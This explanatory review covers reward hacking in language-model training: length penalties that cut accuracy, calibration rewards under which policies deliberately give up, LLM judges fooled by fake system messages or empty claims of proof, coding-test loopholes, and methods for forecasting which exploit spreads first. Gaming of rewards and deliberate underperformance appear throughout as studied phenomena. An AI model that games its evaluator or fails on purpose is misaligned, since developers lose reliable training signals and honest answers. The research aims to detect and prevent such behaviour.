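The "python" run rewarded a feature to see how fast it would spread. Developers usually want to limit a feature's spread. They can subtract points for an overused feature or make its reward depend on whether the answer is correct. They can also train an otherwise identical policy without the change, which makes the effects easier to attribute than those in comparisons of finished models.

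### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported a GRPO experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the answers, and the researchers subtracted 4 or 8 points for every hundred tokens, or nothing in the control runs. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

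The next test covered general knowledge, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. The policy gave its best guess and the probability that it was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the guesses with reference answers. Another 1,000 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
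| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Power of confidence to tell right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers dropped when the user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The fifth row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. At 8 points, the changes in length, TriviaQA accuracy, confidence and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones were all statistically significant. At 4 points, the changes in confidence and accuracy were smaller and mostly within the margin of error. Training without a penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the decline.

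The gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, with about four-fifths of that growth coming from lower accuracy and the rest from higher confidence. The four runs also seem to have differed a lot. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at 8 points is 0.29 to 0.52, whereas sampling 1,000 questions would by itself give an uncertainty of only about ±0.03.

### Why other features move

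Lamparth and colleagues call this pattern reward bias substitution. In their account, penalising one feature shifts optimisation pressure onto other features correlated with it. Language models tend to hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. Under a length penalty, a policy that drops its hedges uses fewer tokens and may also score higher with the reward model.

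Their mathematical example shows that confidence can rise even if its own reward stays the same. The features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, in which case the covariance formula for weak optimisation is exact at any strength. Suppose the strength is 1, and we measure each feature in standard deviations of the base policy's answers. The reward model gives length a weight of 1, confidence 0.5 and correct content 1. Length has a correlation of −0.4 with confidence, because long answers hedge more, and 0.3 with correct content. (These numbers are invented.)

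When the reward model rewards length, training raises confidence by 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1. If the developer removes the reward for length, training raises confidence by 0.5, and the gain in correct content falls from 1.3 to 1.0.

"Pressure moving" only loosely describes this example. The weight on confidence stays at 0.5, and the reward for length had been holding confidence down. The loss of content comes entirely from its correlation with length, so it would have happened even if confidence had not changed. The description fits better if training always stops at the same KL divergence, because removing one reward then leaves more of the KL budget for the others.

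A developer who adjusts one weight at a time can miss such effects, whereas the cost-aware scoring rule in Kenya set all its weights together. But correlations measured elsewhere may not predict which feature will change. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training runs, sycophancy did not change significantly under a length penalty, although this correlation suggested it might increase. The original model already gave in to most objections, which left less room for an increase.

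### Identical test scores, different outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens to true quality and to other spurious features after training. If quality rises, the correction is a success when no other spurious feature moves and what they call a contaminated success when one does. If another spurious feature moves without a rise in quality, the correction is a substitution. If no other spurious feature moves and quality falls, the developer has overcorrected. If neither changes, the correction has had no meaningful effect. The category can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction.

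Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as those in the RewardBench benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. In their proof, only the base policy changes, while the test answers, the reward model and the correction stay the same. The table continues the invented example, in which the developer removes the reward for length.

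| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with content | Change in confidence | Change in content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

The correlations are calculated across each base policy's own answers. The benchmark contains the same answers in all four cases, so its scores are identical.

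Benchmark scores can still be informative, even though the theorem rules out a guarantee. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results.

The proof also assumes that the test answers don't come from the base policy. A developer who samples the base policy's answers to each prompt, and knows their scores, features and quality, can use the reweighting formula to calculate what ideal training would do. The theorem is therefore a reason to measure correlations on the policy that will be trained, but it doesn't show that prediction before training is impossible.

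A second theorem states that measuring the policies before and after the correction does distinguish the outcomes. This follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which refer to these measurements. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction by best-of-N or a short training run on at least two different base policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. Such a test can still miss a feature that nobody thought to measure.

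### Thirty papers and two corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

Five of the works show quality falling in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' re-test. In one of the five, Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. On one dataset this reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On another, the resulting policy won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, but on a third it won 57%.

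Another twelve studies report that trained or selected answers improved, but they don't track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen don't isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence. Most of the studies could not have detected substitution, but that doesn't show it was common.

The re-test covered two corrections for length bias. The first, which Huang and colleagues published in 2025, fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. The second, from Fein and colleagues' *One Bias After Another*, finds the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. For each prompt, five reward models chose the best of 64 answers written by a small Llama model. An automatic judge compared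 the choices made with and without each correction, adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation of score with length before correction | Win rate, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | +0.168 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1 (8B) | +0.134 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | +0.088 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (8B) | +0.065 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
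| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

Subtracting the curve cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled the answers to all prompts. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores, so a curve fitted to all prompts at once can correct for differences between prompts while distorting the choice among answers to the same prompt.

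Removing the direction helped with four of the five reward models. It helped most with DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for length. With that model, it also raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 32.8% to 36.4%. It made results worse with the only model that already slightly preferred shorter answers. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests measuring how much weight the evaluator gives a feature before correcting for it.

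Three of the researchers who ran this comparison also developed the more successful method, and they did not tune the other method for each reward model. Most of the differences are only one or two percentage points. The re-test measured no feature other than length, so where quality fell, the results don't show whether the cause was substitution or overcorrection.

### Did the shorter answers simply lose information?

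A simpler explanation for the GRPO result is that shorter answers have less content, which does happen. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which two methods of suppressing length more than doubled reward models' error rate on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer answer.

The penalty was also strong enough to make a policy drop useful content. At 8 points per hundred tokens, cutting 34 tokens reduces the penalty by 2.7 points. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 2.7 points higher than another is preferred about 94% of the time, so a policy could increase its reward by writing an answer that readers would nearly always reject in favour of a slightly longer one.

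Missing content doesn't explain the fall on TriviaQA very well, though. A guess and a probability take only a few words, so they can be kept short without leaving anything out. MMLU accuracy did not fall, but MMLU answers are single letters, and the right answer is listed among the options.

Substitution doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy either. A policy can overstate its confidence and still make the same guess, so higher confidence alone would not change accuracy. The penalised policies might have refused more questions or become generally worse at recalling facts. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. They consider them an unlikely cause, but part of their argument concerns how confidence scores are scaled, which has little to do with whether a policy refuses. They also cite an earlier experiment on three other models in which training with a length penalty still led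 to over-cautious refusals.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can damage something other than length, and that a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed the damage. It provides weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers did not count hedges in the policies' ordinary answers or measure how much this reward model favoured stated confidence. They also did not measure how easily confidence could change compared with other features, so the result can't show whether a penalty pushes a policy towards the next-easiest feature. They used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

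### Making false confidence costly

A length penalty costs a useful long answer as much as a padded one. A reward can instead treat the same feature differently in right and wrong answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does this for stated confidence by combining a point for a correct answer with a Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950. If c is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, the policy receives

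1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer, and −c² for a wrong one

If the policy is right with probability p, its average reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the policy does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the policy also gets more reward by answering correctly more often.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right 90% of the time | Average if right 30% of the time |
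|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The policy can still write "90%" equally easily on every question. But claiming 90% instead of 30% lowers its average reward by 0.36 on questions it gets right 30% of the time, and raises it by 0.36 on questions it gets right 90% of the time. Stated confidence therefore meets Spence's condition that sending a signal must hurt weak senders more than strong ones.

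The Brier version needs a reliable check of correctness, unlike Leng and colleagues' formula, which relied on a reward model's scores. This limits the Brier version mostly to questions with known answers. It also applies only to the number the policy states, so the policy's explanation could still sound more certain than is justified.

### When giving up pays better than trying

Small changes to such a reward can create a new exploit. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, a policy whose stated confidence matches its chance p of being right averages a reward of 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. At p = 0.3, the average is −0.12. The policy could instead earn zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which incurs no Brier penalty.

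Tan, Lin and colleagues compared 13 rewards on three small models in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). They proved which rewards make honesty and effort the best strategy, and called deliberate failure under the other rewards "confidence reward hacking". The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) after training. The HotpotQA questions come with source texts, but the researchers removed two of the texts at random, so some questions were hard to answer.

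| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 32.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 31.2% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
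| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1% | 19.2% | 22.6% | 31.7% |

Training with the standard Brier reward kept nearly all the accuracy of training on correctness alone. With the doubled version, accuracy on HotpotQA fell in relative terms by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if the policy gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. Some policies ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

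The logarithmic score punishes confident errors more severely than the Brier score does. When it is combined with correctness, a policy earns more reward by giving up if its success rate is below about 65%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports this failure in a toy prediction task where success was rare. The policy trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never correct. The policy trained with the Brier score was correct 34.4% of the time.

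The incentive does not fully predict the behaviour. On hard BigMath questions, the model was right only about a third of the time, yet the doubled Brier score hardly reduced its accuracy. The model answers most of the dataset's easy questions correctly, so a general habit of giving up would have lost reward there. That might explain the difference, but Tan and colleagues did not test it and left open when such hacking occurs.

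A proof about the best strategy doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier–log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, rewards both honesty and effort. But after training with it, accuracy on medium DeepMath questions was more than 40% lower than with the reward for correctness alone. This result is an exception to their summary that accuracy stayed largely similar under all the safe rewards.

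The rewards also affected confidence as intended. Training on correctness alone left the Qwen model the most overconfident, while the version trained with the Brier reward was well calibrated on BigMath. Most other models and datasets showed the same trend. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Lamparth and colleagues combined the Brier reward with a length penalty, which would have tested whether the Brier reward prevents the loss of calibration.

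### Paying only for citations that support the claim

*DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write long research reports, applies the same principle to citations. It splits each report into claims and collects the passages cited for each one. A language model judges whether the passages are relevant to the claim and whether they support it fully (1 point), partially (0.5) or not at all (0). The reward combines support and relevance as a harmonic mean, so a relevant passage that only partially supports the claim earns 0.67 and one that doesn't support it earns nothing. A separate part of the reward is the share of citations that lead to a document the system retrieved.

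Under this reward, adding "as studies by Hale and by Moreno have shown" to the stale-bread answer would not raise the score, because no retrieved document matches either name. The judge is also given the source text, unlike the judges that Hou and colleagues tested.

A policy might try to avoid the citation check by citing nothing. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which adapts the DR Tulu reward, has the judge decide whether each uncited claim needs a citation. Uncited factual statements get a support score of zero, but transitions and summaries are not penalised.

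*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) applies a stricter rule, comparing the chosen citations with a reference list and setting this part of the score to zero if any citation is invented. Each extra citation therefore adds risk. If each had a 2% chance of being invented, a text with three citations would be penalised about 6% of the time and one with ten about 18% of the time. The system also limits each paragraph to 12 citations.

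A policy could still exploit these rewards to some extent. A supported claim can be false if the source is wrong. Because the DR Tulu and DEEPRUBRIC rewards average over claims, a policy could also raise its score by adding obvious claims that are easy to support or leaving out important ones that are hard to support. Other parts of the reward, such as a checklist of what the report should cover, would have to discourage this.

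*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with a reward that combines citations and checklists. On a benchmark of research reports, the combined reward raised the overall score from 34.8 to 37.5 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 39.3 to 42.0 for a 30-billion-parameter model. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the reports for qualities such as insight and readability. The scores suggest that rewarding evidence need not make reports worse, but they do not measure how often the citations supported the text.

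## Predictions made before training

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues reported the closest test of the proposal so far. They trained a policy on mathematics problems and used a language model to judge each answer against the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept degenerate answers, including unsupported claims to be right and text written to look like an instruction to the grader. The researchers tried to predict which of 14 such patterns the policy would exploit first.

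### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as the policy's propensity to write it multiplied by the judge's false-positive rate for it. They then multiply exposure by 256, the number of answers used in each training step, to get the expected number of rewarded answers per step.

Two of their runs show why both numbers matter. Each involved two main patterns, which propensity and false-positive rate ranked in opposite orders.

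| Run | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure (rewarded answers per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Appeal to authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 |
| A | Empty claim of a proof | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 |
| B | Empty claim of a proof | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 |

In run A, the judge accepted the claim of a proof more often, but the policy wrote the appeal to authority 3.6 times as often. In run B, the policy wrote the fake system message more often, but the judge accepted the claim of a proof three times as often. In both runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, which was the appeal to authority in run A and the claim of a proof in run B. Testing only the judge would have led to the wrong prediction for run A, as would only sampling the policy for run B.

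### The 36 main runs

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. On its own, it produced only 19 such patterns in 174,760 answers, which would have kept exposure below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every one. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught it the patterns by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns.

They prepared three starting policies this way. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples for one policy, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, regardless of how often judges accepted it. This kept propensity and false-positive rate from being correlated, as they might be if judges happened to accept a format the policy already favoured.

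The researchers measured false-positive rates by submitting each pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They measured propensity from each starting policy's answers to hard and easy questions, 4,000 of each. Then they ran GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. They did 24 runs with four judges, half on hard questions and half on easy ones. Nine runs used three other judges and only hard questions, and three control runs used a policy that had not learned the patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of answers that used it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

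Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 and the highest propensity in only two, and in five it had neither.

The researchers also tested how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest in the first 24 runs. They used the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. The AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. Exposure's lead over false-positive rate is small, probably because there were many patterns that the judges almost never accepted, and false-positive rate is enough to rule those out. Exposure had a much larger lead in ranking the remaining patterns, which is a harder test.

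A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether training would lead to exploitation. One judge was 97.9% accurate, but exploitation occurred in all three of its runs on hard questions. The model it was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, but exploitation occurred in only one of its three runs, because it accepted the patterns less often.

The 12 runs are not fully independent because they started from only three fine-tuned policies. But the result also held for the three judges the researchers had set aside, where the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all five runs that showed exploitation.

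Exposure also predicted when exploitation began, which was roughly at step 280 divided by the exposure. This would follow if each pattern needed a fairly fixed number of rewarded answers before exploitation began, though the actual numbers ranged from 234 to 804. At an exposure of 1, the formula gives step 280, close to the end of the run, so some patterns that were never exploited might have been in a longer run.

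### Ten predictions on record

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions for ten further runs before training. In four of them, a rule rejected one pattern, as if a developer had patched the judge. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four, propensity in two and false-positive rate in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's answers in general, so writing it brought almost no advantage.

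The other six runs included A and B from the table. The researchers taught each policy only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with either false-positive rate or propensity. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six runs. These were clear cases, because the researchers trained a policy only if the highest exposure was at least 1.3 times the next highest and the disagreement was statistically stable. They dropped another pair that did not qualify.

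In all nine runs with a correct prediction, exploitation began within the recorded 90% window. But in the two-pattern runs it always began early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so the timing formula shifted somewhat even when only the fine-tuning data changed.

### Why a second pattern can take over

In six runs, counting both main and additional runs, a second pattern increased rapidly after the first had. In each of them, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first.

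The change follows from how GRPO compares answers within a group. In one pair of runs, the judge accepted 69% of answers with one pattern, 86% of answers with another, and about 21% of the starting policy's answers overall. At first both patterns did far better than average, and the first received more rewards because the policy wrote it about four times as often. Once the first pattern filled most groups, average acceptance approached 69% and that pattern no longer had an advantage, but the second was still 17 points above average. The second pattern began to spread rapidly 10 steps after the first in one run and 130 steps after it in the other, and had replaced it by step 300 in both.

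For the second pattern to take over, the policy must also keep writing it. In run A, the policy had stopped claiming a proof, so the appeal to authority remained dominant even though the judge accepted it less often. Propensity therefore matters most for which pattern comes first, while the false-positive rate has more influence on which one lasts.

### Why only hard questions led to exploitation

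The starting model had solved each hard question in one or two of eight attempts and each easy question in five to seven. All exploitation in the main runs happened on hard questions. Patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy questions.

In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of answers that the judge accepts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 19–23% of answers to hard questions and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. The advantage of an accepted answer was therefore about 1.7 to 2.0 on hard questions but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

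Rejected answers also count, which makes the contrast sharper. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than the average answer to a hard question. On easy questions it does no better than average, so training has no reason to spread it. Exposure misses this because it counts rewards without comparing them with what other answers earn. Lyu and colleagues propose a correction:

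propensity × (false-positive rate − q) / √(q(1 − q))

This is the covariance between the pattern and the reward, divided by the reward's standard deviation, so it agrees with the covariance formula for weak optimisation. Using it raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by lowering the scores of patterns on easy questions. The hard and easy questions came from different mixtures of two datasets, so difficulty may not be the only reason for the contrast.

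### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that propensity and the judge's behaviour together predict the first exploit better than either does alone. But the policy was small, and the researchers had to raise its propensities artificially. If their timing formula is extrapolated to the natural rate, the first exploit would appear more than 11,000 steps into training, far beyond any of their runs. The prediction also covers only patterns that someone has already listed, and a larger policy may find others.

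A degenerate answer consists almost entirely of one pattern, which leaves little room for others, whereas a single answer can be long, confident and full of citations. All 14 patterns are also worthless as answers, whereas a long or confident answer can be good. The experiment therefore tested the evaluator's weight and one measure of how easy a feature is to change, but it could not test whether a feature's tie to quality adds anything to the prediction.

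### Predicting when hacking will dominate

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), published a month earlier, seems to contradict the claim that propensity is important. It collected 325 training runs in which Qwen models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. One environment let the model write the function that tested its own code, and the other rewarded code that passed only the examples shown in the question. The study defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the answers exploited such a loophole.

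A policy that hacked more often before training could take considerably longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than one that hacked less often. That time also varied widely for the same starting policy, depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled per problem.

Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step, it samples answers, calculates which ones received higher rewards than others to the same problem, and adjusts the probabilities. Unlike the simple reweighting formula, the simulator also allows an answer to one problem to change the probabilities for others.

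The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the larger model's onset under eight other training set-ups. The predicted median onset differed from the actual one by 11.3% on average, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 across set-ups. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same set-up gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. One set-up had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never reached 50% and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

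Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within a run, keeping the training set-up almost constant, while Deng and colleagues compared set-ups and put all hacks into one category. Deng and colleagues' simulator can therefore predict when hacking will dominate, but not which hack. Propensity can determine the order of patterns within a run even if other factors determine how fast the whole run proceeds. The early exploitation in the two-pattern runs fits this explanation, since exposure predicted the order correctly but the timing less accurately.

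They also agree about competition from correct answers. In the programming runs, hacking came sooner when the easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that correct answers were rarer among the harder problems that came later, so hacks faced less competition. Hacking also came sooner with more samples per problem, presumably because a rare hack was then more likely to appear.

The simulator could help a developer choose among set-ups. The researchers designed four problem orders, then selected them using the simulator. In real training, these orders delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. But fitting the simulator required runs in the environment where the smaller model had already learned to hack, so it can't be used to predict hacking through a loophole that no run has yet found.

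### Questions put to a policy during training

Another approach is to start training and look for early signs of reward hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, proposed that a policy first learns how to fool its evaluator and only later does so regularly. They call this ability PRIME.

In their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter coding model earned reward for passing tests that had three known loopholes. At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model the same set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and what loophole it might use. Two other language models scored the replies. The PRIME score was the share of hacked programs for which the model scored at least 4 out of 5 on all three questions.

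The score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking reached a sustained 25% of answers. It also added information about later hacking that the current hacking rate did not provide. Checkpoints with a high score but less than 5% hacking averaged 37% hacking twenty steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that had a low score but already hacked 15–30% of the time.

When the researchers switched to a reward without the loopholes, hacking fell from 40% of answers to 6% within 20 steps, while the score hardly changed. After they restored the original reward, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that rate the first time. The policy had therefore kept the ability to hack even while it rarely did so.

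This method gives a warning only once training has begun. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold to describe their data, although they report the same order for nearby values. The method may also work less well for style, because a policy can drift towards longer answers without being able to explain why they score well, whereas exploiting a programming test requires some idea of what the test checks.

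### Forecasts for lists, formatting and length

Wang, Zhang and colleagues published the closest equivalent for stylistic features, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, also in November 2026. They predicted how policies would change after a developer altered their reward model. They started with six 1.7-billion-parameter policies that had already been trained for 600 steps. They then trained each policy for another 200 steps with each of eight altered reward models and an unaltered control copy, for a total of 54 runs.

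To alter a reward model, the researchers deleted one feature from existing answers and retrained the model to give more or less weight to the difference between the original and edited versions. The features were headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. Before the training runs, the researchers recorded forecasts from two methods.

The first method, which resembles the proposal, weights each feature by how much deleting it lowers the score. It then combines the change in these weights between the old and new reward models with how much the features vary, separately and together, among a policy's answers to the same prompt. The second method samples 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, scores them with both reward models, and calculates the covariance between each feature and the change in score, without measuring weights.

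| Feature | Change explained by separate weights | Change explained by covariance with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold text | 87% | 71% |
| List markers | 66% | 91% |
| Length | 7% | 84% |
| All three together | 50% | 82% |

(The researchers left out two of the altered reward models, following a rule set in advance, because many answers had grown to the maximum length.)

Both methods correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes in the four deletable features for which the forecasts agreed across policies. The methods differed mainly on length, which had no weight of its own because the researchers could not delete it separately. When a reward model gave headers more weight, the long answers that contained them also scored higher, and the policies wrote longer answers. A developer who had measured only the weights of headers and lists would have missed most of this increase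 in length.

The weights also depended on one another. Deleting headers and bold text lowered the original reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Editing one feature at a time can therefore understate how much formatting as a whole affects an evaluator's score.

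The covariance method also worked for three ordinary upgrades, in which a reward model trained on more data replaced the original. It explained 66% of the resulting change, using a scaling factor fixed from the earlier runs. With GRPO, it explained 75%.

Quality was harder to forecast. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured hacking as the gap between the reward model's score and the average score of two stronger reward models. Over steps 20 to 30, their predicted ranking of the altered reward models by the change in this gap had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured ranking. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the alterations that had looked best early on tended to end up worst. The three ordinary upgrades kept their order. The researchers traced part of the reversal to policies that moved unusually far after a feature lost value, but could not predict this.

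These results support measuring both the evaluator and the policy, but the experiments didn't test the whole proposal. The policies had already been trained for 600 steps, so the forecasts were about how they would respond to a new reward model, not which feature a policy at the start of training would exploit first. The experiments also didn't test hedging, tone or citations.

### Why tone and citations may be harder to forecast

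*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, provides evidence about confidence. The study trained policies with reward models built on either Qwen or Llama and asked them about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and similar things. The Qwen policy invented details in 83% of its answers before training. This rose to 97% with the Qwen reward model and fell to 17% with the Llama one. With the Llama reward model, the policy also stopped answering 67% of ordinary factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

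Testing the Qwen reward model before training would have predicted the first result, because the model already scored invented details above honest uncertainty. Testing the Llama reward model would not have predicted the second, because it neither favored nor penalized answers that avoided the question when they came from the untrained Qwen policy. It favored them only when they came from the trained policy. Measurements on the base policy's answers can therefore miss a preference that matters later.

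By contrast, training hardly changed how often the policies repeated a user's mistake, among answers that committed to a view. Both reward models scored answers about equally whether or not they repeated the mistake, while the two stronger reward models rated the sycophantic answers much lower. A feature can therefore be common and harmful without spreading if the evaluator doesn't reward it.

For citations, propensity may be the main obstacle. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counted an average of 0.09 citations per answer in base models and 1.31 in the finished versions. At most 9% of the base models' answers therefore contained a citation, and at that rate, at most about half of GRPO groups of eight would include such an answer. The study registered its hypotheses in advance, but these figures compare finished models with their base versions and don't show that propensity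 could have predicted the increase.

### A test for five stylistic features

A direct test of the proposal would measure all five features in the base policy before any reinforcement learning.

| Feature | Measure in the policy's answers | Edit for the evaluator to score | Check on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Variation in tokens among answers to one prompt | Add or remove repetition | Whether readers learn more from the longer version |
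| Lists | Share of answers with a list | Turn prose into a list and back | Whether readers find and understand the information more easily |
| Hedging | Hedges per claim | Add or remove a hedge | Whether the hedged claims are the ones likely to be wrong |
| Tone | Ratings of how confident the answer sounds | Rephrase with the same facts | Whether readers judge correctly how far to trust the answer |
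| Citations | Number of sources cited | Add a real but irrelevant source | Whether the source supports the claim |

Tone is the hardest feature to measure reliably. *PoEM* (2026), another attempt to predict the results of reinforcement learning, scores formality partly by word length and contractions. A program can measure both with little compute, but a formal answer can still express doubt, so a test of confidence would also need human ratings.

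Exposure doesn't apply directly, because a reward model scores answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. The natural replacement is weight times variance, as in the covariance formula. In an invented example with uncorrelated features, lists appear in 50% of answers and add 0.4 points to the score, hedges appear in 20% and add 1 point, and citations appear in 3% and add 2 points. The products are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.06, so hedges should spread fastest at first. We would instead predict citations from weight alone, or lists from propensity alone. A test needs cases like this, where the predictions differ, to compare the explanations.

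Researchers would have to create some of these cases, and the methods in the two November studies would work well together. Lyu and colleagues changed propensity by fine-tuning the policy, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed the evaluator's weights by retraining the reward model. An experiment using both methods would show whether changing only a feature's propensity, or only its weight, changes which feature spreads first. It should also record the covariance forecast, which may work better than separate measurements when features tend to appear together.

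Wang, Hao and colleagues changed the size of the bonus in the experiment with equal bonuses and found that a feature's link to good answers still predicted the order in which features took off. A test should therefore include features with similar propensities, some that accompany good answers and some that don't.

How strongly a feature is tied to quality needs a separate prediction. If the evaluator's score already determines the training, the strength of this tie shouldn't affect which feature spreads, but it should predict whether quality rises or falls as the feature spreads. Testing this would require people or factual checks to assess the trained policy's answers, because another reward model may share the first one's preferences. The assessment should continue well beyond the first 30 steps, given that the ranking reversed in the formatting experiment. Hard and easy questions also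 need separate forecasts, because the value of a hedge and the competition from correct answers differ between them.

Such a test would be feasible at the scale of the existing studies. Lyu and colleagues used about 242 GPU hours for their whole project, and the 54 formatting runs took about 770 GPU hours.
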